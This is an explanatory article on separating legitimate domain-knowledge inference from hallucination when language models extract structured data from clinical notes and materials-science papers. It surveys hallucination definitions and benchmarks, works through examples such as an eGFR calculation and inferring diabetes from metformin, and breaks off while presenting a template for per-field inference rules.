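# Telling domain knowledge from hallucination when language models extract data from scientific and medical text

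## What counts as domain knowledge and what counts as hallucination

Extraction means filling the fields of a fixed record with information stated in a given document. Cancer registries extract data from pathology reports, and hospitals extract it from clinic notes. In materials science, according to *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), extraction turns published papers into structured data on experiments and how the materials performed.

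Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it, have made data extraction systems much easier to set up. The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) compares them with earlier, specialised models. SciBERT learned from 1.14 million scientific articles and MatBERT from 50 million paragraphs of materials papers, and both then needed further training for each task. A general-purpose model can start from written instructions instead.

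Such a model also brings domain knowledge to the job, because its training text included pharmacology and crystallography, among other subjects. The job is often impossible without that knowledge. For example, a model can't interpret "BID" in a prescription unless it has learned that the abbreviation means twice a day. But the same knowledge can also lead the model to add a fact to a patient's record that the patient's note does not contain. The usual word for this is hallucination, which researchers use for at least two different things.

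### Two small documents

Two invented texts make the difference concrete. The first is a clinical note:

> 62-year-old man, seen for follow-up. Metformin 500 mg BID. BP 152/94. Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL.

Metformin lowers blood sugar. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The second text is a sentence from a materials paper:

> TiO2 films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h were anatase, with a band gap of 3.25 eV, while films annealed at 800 °C were rutile.

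Anatase and rutile are two crystal forms of titanium dioxide. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through the material.

A source document is the one text that a record is supposed to describe. Some fields in the record need only stated values, which the document gives outright or which follow from its words alone. If the document says that a patient takes 500 mg of metformin twice a day, the 500 mg dose and the 1,000 mg daily total are both stated values. Normalisation changes the form of a stated value but not its content, for example by rewriting 450 °C as 723 K.

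A model may go further beyond the text when filling in other fields. It may enter type 2 diabetes under "diagnosis", since that is what doctors mostly prescribe metformin for, or 3.0 eV under "band gap" for the 800 °C film, since that is the handbook figure for rutile. Neither value is in the text, and deciding whether either belongs in the record is harder than it looks.

### Two questions under one word

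Does the document support the value? Is the value true? The answers vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | The value is true | The value is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports it** | The record gives metformin 500 mg BID, and the man does take that dose. | The record gives creatinine 1.4 mg/dL, as the note does, but the laboratory reported 1.1 and someone mistyped it. |
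| **The document does not support it** | The record gives the melting point of TiO2 as about 1,840 °C. | The record lists a penicillin allergy that the note never mentions and the man does not have. |

Nobody disputes the top left and bottom right cells, but the other two cause confusion. A system that copies the mistyped creatinine has extracted it correctly, while one that silently changes it to 1.1 has not, even though 1.1 is the right value. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, gives a simpler example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination, even though water is odourless.

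Some definitions of hallucination deliberately combine whether the source supports a claim with whether the claim is true. The scoring guide in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) has a single yes-or-no label for any claim that the input does not support or that is medically false. An impossible dose copied from a note would get the same mark as one the model made up. That may suit a study of clinical advice, but in extraction it hides whether the error came from the note or the model.

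*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two criteria for hallucination. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference text does not entail. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific claim that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true claim the reference does not entail is therefore hallucinated under the first criterion but not the second.

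To see how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions by hand for factual correctness. They compared those labels with the verdicts of judge models, which are language models that grade an output against a text. When told to check faithfulness, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of the 300 answers from one generator and missed one error. When told to check factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts barely changed between the two prompts, so the results also depend on how a judge interprets a vague instruction. The experiment counted the extra flags from the faithfulness prompt as mistakes, but in extraction they would often be right. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the intended target when a task supplies the evidence.

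Clinical documentation shows a gap of similar size. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Augnito, used a judge model to check clinical notes that a language model had written from 100 doctor-patient conversations. When the judge flagged everything that nobody had said aloud, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable clinical inference and could look up terms in medical vocabularies, the rate for the same notes fell by a factor of almost four, to 9.1%. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%, but the similar averages don't establish that the judge and the annotators objected to the same claims.

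One solution is to specify in advance what the judge should compare the output with. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation state its "reference world" and its conflict policy, the rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

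For extraction, the reference world is the source document, which takes precedence in any conflict. Liu and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only when it is false in the reference world, and they allow a third status, "unknown". Their summarisation example stipulates that the article describes events completely, but no clinic note describes a patient completely. The penicillin allergy would therefore be classed as unknown and go undetected, unless the extraction rules also require a field to be left empty when the document doesn't provide the information.

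### How the distinction developed

The term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Work on summarisation then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source can neither confirm nor refute. Maynez and colleagues (2020) argued in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that additions are acceptable when they improve the summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. They also reported that the field had no consensus on this.

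Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, extracted 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items from 800 news summaries by the model BART. They checked each item first against the article and then against the web. The articles supported 67.69% of the items. Another 15.54% were absent from the article but true, and 14.83% were absent and either false or impossible to confirm, so about half of the added material was correct. For example, one summary changed the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

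For each item, their detector uses the probability that a model would produce it from the rest of the summary alone and the probability that it would do so when also given the article. A simple baseline that only looked for the item's words in the article was almost as accurate at spotting hallucinations (92.93% against 93.09%), but much less accurate at telling true items from false ones (81.25% against 90.95%). The two tasks need different evidence, and spotting hallucinations is much easier, at least for names and numbers in news.

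A second line of work concerns what "support" means. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". For example, if P gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first album, the hearer will accept that he was 25 when it came out.

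The generic hearer is an idealisation, and Rashkin and colleagues concede that real annotators differ in domain expertise and will judge differently. A cardiologist and a layperson, for example, understand different things from "BP 152/94". Both AIS and FaithBench provide the least evidence about texts where domain knowledge matters most, because they exclude material that annotators find too specialised. The AIS instructions let annotators flag a source that takes expert-level knowledge to understand, and flagged items are left out of the scores. FaithBench removed passages full of European sports terms that its annotators could not understand.

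FaithBench uses two labels for the disputed middle ground. A hallucination is "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would find it acceptable, and "questionable" if people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination. Model rankings depend on which labels are counted. On the benchmark's deliberately hard passages, 49.18% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, which made it fourth best of ten models. Counting questionable and benign ones as well raised the share to 83.61% and moved the model down to seventh. The two middle labels are hard to apply consistently, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' agreement on them was low.

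Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* for keeping factuality and hallucination entirely separate. They define factuality as correctness against an outside authority, and hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or input. A model that faithfully repeats an error from its training data is therefore wrong but not hallucinating. They also count content as an "intrinsic" hallucination if the input doesn't support it, even if the input doesn't contradict it. If a model enters 3.0 eV in the band gap field for the rutile film, that value is an intrinsic hallucination in HalluLens, a benign one in FaithBench and a factual one for Cao and colleagues. Hallucination rates from these papers can't be compared without first checking which definition produced them.

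### VeriGray's formal classes

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the VeriGray benchmark, gives the clearest definitions so far. It sorts each sentence by what the source document, D, entails, alone or together with knowledge of the outside world, E. D ⊨ c means that claim c must be true if everything in D is true, and D ⊭ c means that c does not follow from D.

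| Class | Condition | Clinical note | Materials sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ c, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation or state in c | He takes metformin 500 mg twice a day. | The 450 °C films had a band gap of 3.25 eV. |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ c, without such equivalents | His metformin adds up to 1,000 mg a day. | The rutile films came from the hotter anneal. |
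| Contradicting | D ⊨ not-c | His systolic pressure was 125. | The 450 °C films had a band gap of 2.5 eV. |
| Fabricated | D entails neither c nor not-c, and D with E does not entail c | He is allergic to penicillin. | The anneal took place in argon. |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ c, but D with E ⊨ c | He takes a drug of the biguanide class. | The 800 °C films have a tetragonal crystal structure. |

Two further labels cover sentences with no factual content and sentences whose class depends on how one reads an ambiguous phrase.

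E leaves out knowledge of language, which Ding and colleagues treat as part of every document, so "BID" can count as stated. But knowledge of language can be hard to separate from knowledge of the world. In their leading example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary reports that he won the Masters Tournament. The two phrases mean the same thing to a golf fan, but Ding and colleagues call the connection world knowledge and label the summary sentence out-dependent. Clinical shorthand raises the same problem. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and knowing the possible meanings isn't enough to choose between them.

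VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, which two graduate students labelled with the help of web searches. Of these sentences, 63% were explicitly supported and 13% implicitly. About 14% were unfaithful, and most of those were fabricated. Across models, an average of roughly 8% of sentences were out-dependent, meaning they relied on outside knowledge. GPT-5 hallucinated in roughly 6% of its sentences, and another 15% were out-dependent or ambiguous, which tied for the largest share of any model. Since ambiguous sentences were rare, GPT-5 probably produced about twice as many out-dependent sentences as hallucinated ones.

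These figures date from 2025, and stronger models have since come out. They also describe summaries of passages that FaithBench chose for their difficulty, so they don't predict how often a field in a clinical record will be wrong. A finding about detection is more likely to carry over. The judge models that Ding and colleagues tested mostly mistook out-dependent sentences for faithful ones. The suggested reason is that a judge uses its own outside knowledge without detecting that it has done so.

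VeriGray assumes that D and E never contradict each other, but real documents contain mistakes. If a paper described rutile as cubic, D and E together would be inconsistent. In classical logic, an inconsistent set of statements entails everything, so any invented claim that did not contradict the paper itself would count as out-dependent. An extraction system has to set aside the part of E that conflicts with the document and, preferably, report the conflict.

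Second, the scheme has no class for misattribution, where a value from the document is attached to the wrong material, patient, date or condition. For example, a model might assign 3.25 eV to the 800 °C film. VeriGray divides such errors among its unfaithful classes, and counts a summary that credits Conor McGregor with his opponent's eighth title defence as contradicting. In a table of measurements, the error should have its own name, because a text search for "3.25 eV" will find the number and appear to confirm the wrong entry.

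### Dividing the out-dependent class

For summaries, one class for everything that needs outside knowledge may be enough. Extraction needs two, and the division that follows goes beyond what VeriGray offers. Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. So if E alone entails a claim, D and E together entail it as well, however irrelevant the document is. The out-dependent class therefore holds two kinds of claim:

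- **Assisted inference:** neither D nor E entails the claim alone, but together they do.
- **Imported fact:** E entails the claim without any help from D.

The claim that the 800 °C films are tetragonal is an assisted inference. It combines the word "rutile" in the sentence with the crystallographic fact that rutile is tetragonal, and it would be false if the films were amorphous. The melting point of titanium dioxide, about 1,840 °C, is an imported fact because it doesn't depend on anything done to these films.

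Some published examples draw on both the source text and outside knowledge, while others draw on outside knowledge alone. In one VeriGray example, an article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize and the summary gives the year as 2014. Working out that year requires both the article's number and knowledge of the prize's history. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, created examples of the second kind by adding stock descriptions to names in correct summaries. In a summary of an article about a court case, "Belfast" became "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom", a description that can be confirmed without the article.

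The division matters for extraction because only an assisted inference gives a reviewer something to check. Such an inference starts from a span, a continuous stretch of the source document that can be cited as evidence. A reviewer can find the word "rutile" and then decide separately whether the rule that leads from rutile to tetragonal is sound. Materials researchers routinely rely on such steps. The workflow in *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), for example, derives missing values from those a paper reports, using known relations of shock physics. An imported fact has no starting point in the text and would stay the same if the document changed. Tests that deliberately edit the document are based on this difference.

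Imported facts do more harm in a record than in prose. "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" reads as background in a sentence, but a table cell can't mark a fact as background. Rashkin and colleagues point out that a fragment such as "25 years old" has to be expanded into the full sentence it stands for before anyone can judge it, and the same is true of a cell. "Rutile has a band gap of about 3.0 eV" is generally true, but in the row for the 800 °C film, under the heading "measured band gap", 3.0 eV means that somebody measured this film and got that number. Neither the paper nor the handbook supports that claim. If forty papers omit the measurement and a model fills in each value from memory, the database will show forty identical results that none of the papers reported.

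Expanding the cell also exposes errors that look like harmless conversions. In a sample conversation from Vachhani and colleagues, a patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the generated note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. The patient never says how much he smoked, and medical knowledge can't establish it. The figure is therefore a fabrication, a value that neither the document nor outside knowledge supports, even though the patient did say he smoked for about fifteen years.

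### Most inferences are only probable

The definitions so far have used strict entailment, and some domain inferences meet that standard. Rutile is always tetragonal. Applying the 2021 CKD-EPI equation to the man's age, sex and creatinine always gives an estimated kidney filtration rate of about 57 mL/min per 1.73 m².

Most of what a clinician or materials scientist would infer from a text is weaker than strict entailment. Metformin makes type 2 diabetes very likely, but doctors also prescribe it for prediabetes. A blood pressure of 152/94 is high, but diagnosing hypertension normally requires raised readings on more than one occasion, and the note has only one. A filtration rate of 57 suggests chronic kidney disease only if it persists for three months. The materials sentence does not name the furnace atmosphere, though air would be a reasonable guess. Strict entailment is not a useful way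 to sort these inferences, because under it they all count as fabrications, like the penicillin allergy.

Researchers encountered this problem early in work on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The original guidelines, which *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces, count a claim as entailed if a typical reader would infer that it is "most likely true". They also allow common background knowledge, such as the fact that a country's president is one of its citizens. So when an annotator or a judge model labels a value as entailed by a text, the label may mean only that the value is probably correct.

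The alternative is to ask for the probability itself. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) showed that crowd workers can give probabilities instead of choosing from fixed categories. In these terms, an assisted inference is a claim that is probable given D and E together but much less probable given E alone, while an imported fact is already probable given E alone. The border between them becomes a matter of degree. By the current American definition, most men in their sixties have hypertension, so a model could write "hypertension" for a 62-year-old man with no blood pressure reading and usually be right.

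*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) warns against averaging probability judgments across annotators, because if one person finds an inference very likely and another very unlikely, the mean describes a moderate view that neither holds. Even a likely explanation can be the wrong thing to record. In one example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a patient has had chest pain for perhaps a year, and the doctor orders a heart tracing and probably a stress test. The generated note lists "stable angina". That may well be the diagnosis, but the doctor ordered the tests to find out, and a colleague who read the note would think the question was settled.

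How probable an inference must be to count as domain knowledge depends on the field and on how people will use it, and published standards for clinical text differ widely. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, count diagnoses the model infers without explicit grounding in the record among the typical hallucinations. Vachhani and colleagues accept peptic ulcer disease as a supported diagnosis for a patient with burning stomach pain, six months of daily ibuprofen and a pending test for ulcer-causing bacteria, although the doctor in the conversation never names it.

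## Deciding which inferences the task allows

Published standards for clinical inference differ so widely that anyone who builds an extraction system has to choose one. Deciding which inferences to allow is easier one field at a time, because a single instruction for the whole record, such as "extract only what the text states", is too general. Few people would object to reading "BID" as "twice a day", but many would object to a diagnosis that no doctor made.

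### Seven uses of domain knowledge

The table lists seven ways of using domain knowledge, roughly from safest to riskiest. An ontology code is an identifier from a standard vocabulary, such as SNOMED CT for clinical terms.

| Use of knowledge | Clinical example | Materials example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding an abbreviation | "BID" becomes "twice a day". | "Na0.8" becomes the full formula of a battery material. | The abbreviation has only one meaning in this document. |
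| Converting a unit | Creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL becomes 124 µmol/L. | A percentage by weight becomes a ratio of atoms. | The original unit is unambiguous. |
| Mapping to an ontology code | "Type 2 diabetes" becomes SNOMED CT 44054006. | "Plastic strain" becomes "fracture strain in compression". | The code means the same as the text. |
| Applying a published formula | Age, sex and creatinine give a kidney filtration rate. | The width of an X-ray peak gives the size of the crystals. | The document gives every input, and the formula fits the case. |
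| Applying a staging or classification rule | The affected lymph nodes give a lymphoma stage. | The composition gives the label "high-entropy alloy". | The document gives every fact that the criteria need. |
| Inferring a condition from something that usually goes with it | Metformin suggests type 2 diabetes. | An 800 °C anneal suggests rutile. | Other explanations are unlikely. |
| Assuming a default condition | The patient fasted before a glucose test. | The laboratory measured a band gap at room temperature. | Silence means that the usual condition applied. |

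The order is only rough, because an abbreviation with three meanings can do more harm than a suitable formula.

Expanding abbreviations, converting units and assigning codes are usually just normalisation, and most systems should allow all three, but even a conversion can depend on an unstated assumption. *LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) contains 1,426 measurements collected from 19 alloy papers to test extraction systems. One of the papers describes adding tungsten carbide to the alloy CoCrFeNi at 10% by weight. The mixture has 0.12 formula units of tungsten carbide for each formula unit of CoCrFeNi if that means 10% of the base alloy's weight, as Chong and Colindres read it, or 0.13 if it means 10% of the finished mixture's weight. They do the calculation in a short function whose comments state the assumption, so a reviewer can check the interpretation and the arithmetic separately.

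Codes are riskier, because the nearest code may not mean quite the same thing as the text. One system that Chong and Colindres tested recorded a strength measured under compression as "yield strength". A second model, which standardised the terms, then filed it as a tensile strength, which is measured by pulling. Chong and Colindres conclude that a model should choose the code while extracting the value, when it still has the context.

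A document may already contain a label that contradicts a classification rule. Two of the 19 papers concern alloys built on four metals. One team calls its alloy medium-entropy, and the other calls its alloy high-entropy. Under a common definition, a high-entropy alloy has at least five elements that each make up 5% to 35% of the atoms, so neither alloy qualifies. The record can hold either the team's label or the result of the rule, but the data field's description has to specify which.

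Default conditions come last because a system fills them in when the paper says nothing. *Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system that produced about 6.3 million records from biomedical papers. In Starling's data on lethal doses, the route by which animals received a substance explained more than half of the variation between measurements of the same molecule. A system that entered "oral" whenever a paper omitted the route could therefore give very different measurements the same label. In its records of whether drugs enter the brain, Starling does assume that the blood-brain barrier is intact unless the paper reports otherwise. This default is easier to defend because it is part of the written task definition and applies to every record.

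### A formula worked through

The running example shows how much a simple calculation can depend on. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation for the kidneys' estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is:

> eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (women only)

S is creatinine in mg/dL. For men, κ is 0.9 and α is −0.302. For women, κ is 0.7 and α is −0.241.

The patient is a 62-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4, so S/κ is 1.4/0.9, or 1.556. That is above 1, so the "min" term equals 1. The "max" term is 1.556^−1.200, or 0.588, and the age term is 0.9938^62, or 0.680. Multiplying 142 by 0.588 and 0.680 gives about 57 mL/min per 1.73 m².

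A woman of the same age with the same creatinine would have an eGFR of about 43, which falls in a worse category of kidney function. The system therefore has to get the patient's sex from the text. Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, found that Llama 2 did not do this reliably. It relied on which sex more often has the symptoms instead of on words such as "he" or "she".

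The 2009 version of the equation, which included a term for race, gives this man 53, or 62 if he is Black. And if the 1.4 in the note is a typing error for 1.1, the correct result is about 76. Someone who sees only "eGFR 57" in the record can't detect any of these problems. It is safer for the model to extract age, sex and creatinine as separate values and for ordinary software to do the calculation. The software also needs to check that the patient is an adult whose creatinine is stable, since the equation is meant only for such patients.

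### What a ban on inference costs

The clearest evidence on what would be lost by banning inference comes from emergency medicine. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used records of 154,834 emergency visits that ended in a hospital admission. They gave models only the information available at admission and asked for the patient's diagnoses. The reference answers were the diagnoses the hospital billed for the emergency visit. Another model had compared these diagnoses with the admission records, and the main scores count only the roughly one-third that a specific finding directly supported.

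Of the supported diagnoses, 43% were explicit, meaning the full title or all its main words appeared in the records. The other 57% were implicit, and a system that copied only matching words would miss them all. But the matching was crude, so if a record has "CAD" and the reference answer is "coronary artery disease", the diagnosis counts as implicit even though finding it takes no diagnostic reasoning. A rule that allowed abbreviations and synonyms would miss fewer than 57% of the diagnoses.

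General-purpose models without extra training found 9% to 31% of the implicit diagnoses, and models specialised in medicine found 3% to 6%. For explicit diagnoses, recall (the share found) was 37% to 65% across both groups. A small model that Li and colleagues trained on other visits from the same hospital found 74% of explicit diagnoses and 56% of implicit ones. A clinician who worked through 1,000 cases did about equally well on both, finding 45% and 48%. Whether the notes name a diagnosis depends on how someone wrote them, and this affected the models much more than the clinician.

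Lifting a ban on inference would recover only part of the loss, because the models in this study were free to infer and still missed most of the implicit diagnoses. Newer general-purpose models may do better, but anyone who permits an inference should first test whether the model can make it.

Materials papers also leave a lot for the reader to infer. One alloy paper in LitXBench describes small grains with a particular crystal structure in one sample and adds that the "other two" samples showed the same features. The paper covers four materials with similar names, so a reader has to realise that only three are the main samples to identify the other two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed the fact.

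Extracting this value requires no knowledge of metallurgy, so it counts as stated, and even a strict rule should allow it. But an instruction to extract only "explicit" values might discourage a model from looking for it. Chong and Colindres consider extracting indirect facts a core weakness of current models. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing values. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.96 for identifying the materials but only 0.60 for describing their internal structure. They attribute the gap to omissions.

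Older models had similar trouble with clinical notes. Wiest and colleagues asked Llama 2 to find five features of worsening liver disease in 500 patient histories. Doctors usually mention cirrhosis and ascites (fluid in the abdomen) by name, and the largest version of the model found 100% and 95% of these cases. Doctors describe the other three features in many ways, such as "pain in the RUQ" (right upper quadrant) for abdominal pain. The same version found 87% of cases of shortness of breath, 84% of abdominal pain and 76% of confusion. Written definitions improved results for shortness of breath and abdominal pain but worsened them for the conditions doctors name outright, which is another reason to write separate rules for each field.

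In *Prompting large language models to extract chemical‒disease relation precisely and comprehensively*, Chen, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could extract which chemicals cause or treat which diseases from 200 articles. They attribute the models' errors mainly to misread implicit meanings. F1 scores started at around 50% and rose by about 20% once the models could use their own knowledge to decide whether two terms meant the same thing.

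That gain calls for some caution. Chen and colleagues' example of "liver disease" and "chronic liver disease" is harmless, since the two terms often refer to the same illness within an article. But they also give "dizziness" as a possible indication of high blood pressure. Dizziness has many other causes, so a system that treats the two as synonyms is inferring a diagnosis from a symptom.

### What permission costs

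*Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (Brens, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts clinical notes into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. FHIR has separate entries for observations, such as a blood pressure reading, and for conditions, such as hypertension. In one example, a note contained a single raised reading and no mention of hypertension. A model with only basic instructions added hypertension as a condition, while the paper's system recorded only the reading. The paper marks its main results as placeholders, so it can't be used to estimate how often this error happens.

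It would be easy to make the same mistake with the running example's single reading of 152/94. Recording only the reading loses nothing, because anyone who uses the data later can apply their own definition of hypertension. They couldn't recover the reading from a record that contained only the word "hypertension".

Models make more errors when applying staging rules than the short criteria might suggest. Prucker, Bressem and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Structured Lymphoma Progression Reports from Cross-sectional Imaging*, ran two models three times each on the radiology reports of 65 lymphoma patients. The models first listed the affected sites stated in the reports, then had to work out the Lugano stage, which the reports don't state. Roughly, stage I is disease in one group of lymph nodes, stage II is disease in several groups on the same side of the diaphragm,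 stage III is disease on both sides, and stage IV is widespread disease outside the lymph nodes. The prompt contained the criteria, so the models didn't have to remember them.

| Accuracy | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected lymph nodes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Affected sites elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lugano stage | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Response to treatment | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counts accuracy one site at a time, while a single missed site can change the patient's stage. The models must also have misapplied the staging criteria. They never added a site that the report didn't mention, and missing a site normally makes a disease look less advanced, yet Prucker and colleagues report that the most common staging mistake was a stage that was too advanced.

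As with the kidney formula, software could apply the mechanical parts of the rule to the sites that the model extracts. But the report may not contain every fact needed for the full stage, which can include the letter A or B to show whether the patient has symptoms such as fever, night sweats or weight loss. Radiology reports don't always mention these symptoms, and Prucker and colleagues left the letter out of their evaluation. A system that wrote "A" whenever the report didn't mention symptoms would be recording that the patient had none, when nobody had established that.

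### From metformin to diabetes

The note in the running example lists metformin but no diagnosis. The numbers below are made up, but they show how to judge whether it would be safe to enter type 2 diabetes.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men in their sixties, 200 have type 2 diabetes, 300 have prediabetes and 500 have neither. Metformin is on the medication lists of 120 men with diabetes, 6 with prediabetes and 1 with neither. A man in this group has a 20% chance of having diabetes if nothing is known about his medication, but a 94% chance (120 of 127) if he takes metformin. Because the prescription raises the probability so much, inferring diabetes from it is an assisted inference and not an imported fact.

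But the system doesn't need to make this inference for all 127 men, because most of their notes give the diagnosis. Suppose that doctors write it down for 108 of the 120 men with diabetes and 3 of the 6 with prediabetes. The remaining 16 notes list metformin without a reason, and 12 of the 16 men have diabetes. The probability of diabetes falls from 94% to 75%, because a missing diagnosis is some evidence that the patient doesn't have the disease. A figure for all metformin users would therefore overstate how safe the inference is in the notes where a system would use it.

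Whether 75% is good enough depends on the purpose of the record. Let F be the harm from a false diagnosis, M the harm from a missing one, and p the probability that the diagnosis is right. Filling in the field has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it empty has an expected harm of p × M. Filling it in is better when p is greater than F / (F + M).

| Purpose of the record | Assumed costs | Required probability | Enter diabetes at 75%? |
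|---|---|---|---|
| Finding possible trial participants, whom a nurse then checks | A missing diagnosis is four times as bad as a false one. | 20% | Yes |
| Estimating how many patients have diabetes | Both are equally bad. | 50% | Yes |
| Updating a patient's own medical record | A false diagnosis is nine times as bad as a missing one. | 90% | No |

Of the 127 men who take metformin, 120 have diabetes. Counting only stated diagnoses gives an estimate of 108. Adding the inference raises it to 124, which is closer to the true figure even though four of the men counted don't have the disease. Those four errors would matter much more in the men's own medical records.

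Clinicians also accept more false alarms when missing something would be dangerous. Li and colleagues looked separately at six urgent conditions, including sepsis, stroke and heart attack. Their clinician caught 78% of the recorded cases, but only 44% of the clinician's warnings matched a recorded diagnosis. The model they trained caught only 54% of cases, but 78% of its warnings matched. Some of the clinician's unmatched warnings may have been sensible suspicions that doctors later ruled out, which billing records don't show. The clinician's approach suits an emergency department, but a research database of confirmed strokes would need fewer false entries.

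### Permissive and strict instructions

Jones and colleagues gave Starling a permissive rule. A judge model checks each record against five criteria. Under one, the supporting text attached to the record may include "reasonable conclusions from stated facts" if the meaning and factual details remain faithful to the paper. Under another, a record fails if it contradicts the paper or adds information that the paper neither states nor allows a reader to infer.

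This rule suits a database that aims to cover as much of the literature as possible, but people and models can disagree about what is reasonable. When two stronger models rechecked the accepted records on how well the body absorbs drugs taken by mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 0.56% and GPT-5.4 rejected 5.06%. For links between genes and diseases, the rates were 0.88% and 5.70%. Other differences between the models may have contributed to the gap, but an error rate measured under such a rule depends on the judge.

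Any two human reviewers gave the same verdict 95.1% of the time on records about whether drugs enter the brain and 90.6% of the time on records about lethal doses. But reviewers passed 97.3% and 94.0% of these records, respectively. Two people passing records at random at those rates would agree about 95% and 89% of the time, so the agreement is weak evidence that the reviewers shared an idea of what is reasonable.

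Brens and colleagues wrote stricter instructions. Their model must not record a condition that the note negates, rules out or mentions only as a hypothesis. It also must not invent a code that is not on a list of candidates. If no candidate fits, it enters only text and leaves out the code, so it does not have to guess.

Even these instructions don't directly address a diagnosis inferred from a measurement, which is the error in their own hypertension example. A stricter rule would be "Record a condition only if the note names it or uses a recognised synonym." That would exclude hypertension inferred from one blood pressure reading and diabetes inferred from metformin, but still allow "T2DM" for type 2 diabetes.

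### Why specialists find these rules hard to write

Specialists often know which inferences they would accept but struggle to turn that knowledge into instructions. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams that needed data from patient notes. The teams could describe what they wanted in ordinary language, and a model turned the description into detailed extraction instructions. Barriers arose in twelve of the fourteen tasks.

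The researchers were poor judges of which tasks would be easy. One expected cancer stage to be simple to extract, but it was among the hardest items because different doctors record different kinds of stage and a patient's stage can change over time. Listing the obstacles that had kept patients from having a colonoscopy was much easier. In one case, a patient's listed residence was temporary housing, and the model inferred that his living situation was an obstacle. The researcher was pleased with the result. Sivaraman and colleagues report no hallucinations in any of the projects, but this inference could have counted as one under a rule that allowed only obstacles named in the notes.

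For some fields, a ban on inference would leave almost nothing to extract. Performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages everyday activities, is often missing from the notes. One clinician teaches students to estimate it by checking recent notes for walking aids or a stay in a nursing home. That advice covers what evidence to look for and where to find it, but a complete rule would also specify which rating each piece of evidence supports and what to enter when neither appears in the notes.

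Other rules concerned which part of the record to trust. One researcher would take a date of diagnosis from a pathology specimen or an operation but never from a doctor's note. Another preferred the diagnostic section of a pathology report to its clinical history. The researchers also expected projects to settle conflicts between sources differently, so a rule that works for one may be wrong for another.

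Missing information also caused errors. The software split long notes into sections, and in one task, which checked whether patients had received further treatment after surgery, it returned negative answers for sections that contained nothing relevant. A patient could therefore be recorded as not having received further treatment simply because a section didn't mention it. The team fixed this by telling the model to return nothing when a section contained no evidence.

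Many of the researchers also avoided editing the generated instructions, which repeated the same points. Rules that specialists are supposed to check should therefore be short and state each point once.

### A template for a rule

Five entries are enough for most fields: the field itself, the premises the system may use, the source of any outside knowledge, the exceptions, and what to write when a premise is missing. The table shows these entries for three fields from the running examples.

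| Entry | Kidney function | Diabetes | Band gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Field** | eGFR, calculated from the note | Diagnosis of type 2 diabetes | Temperature during the band gap measurement |
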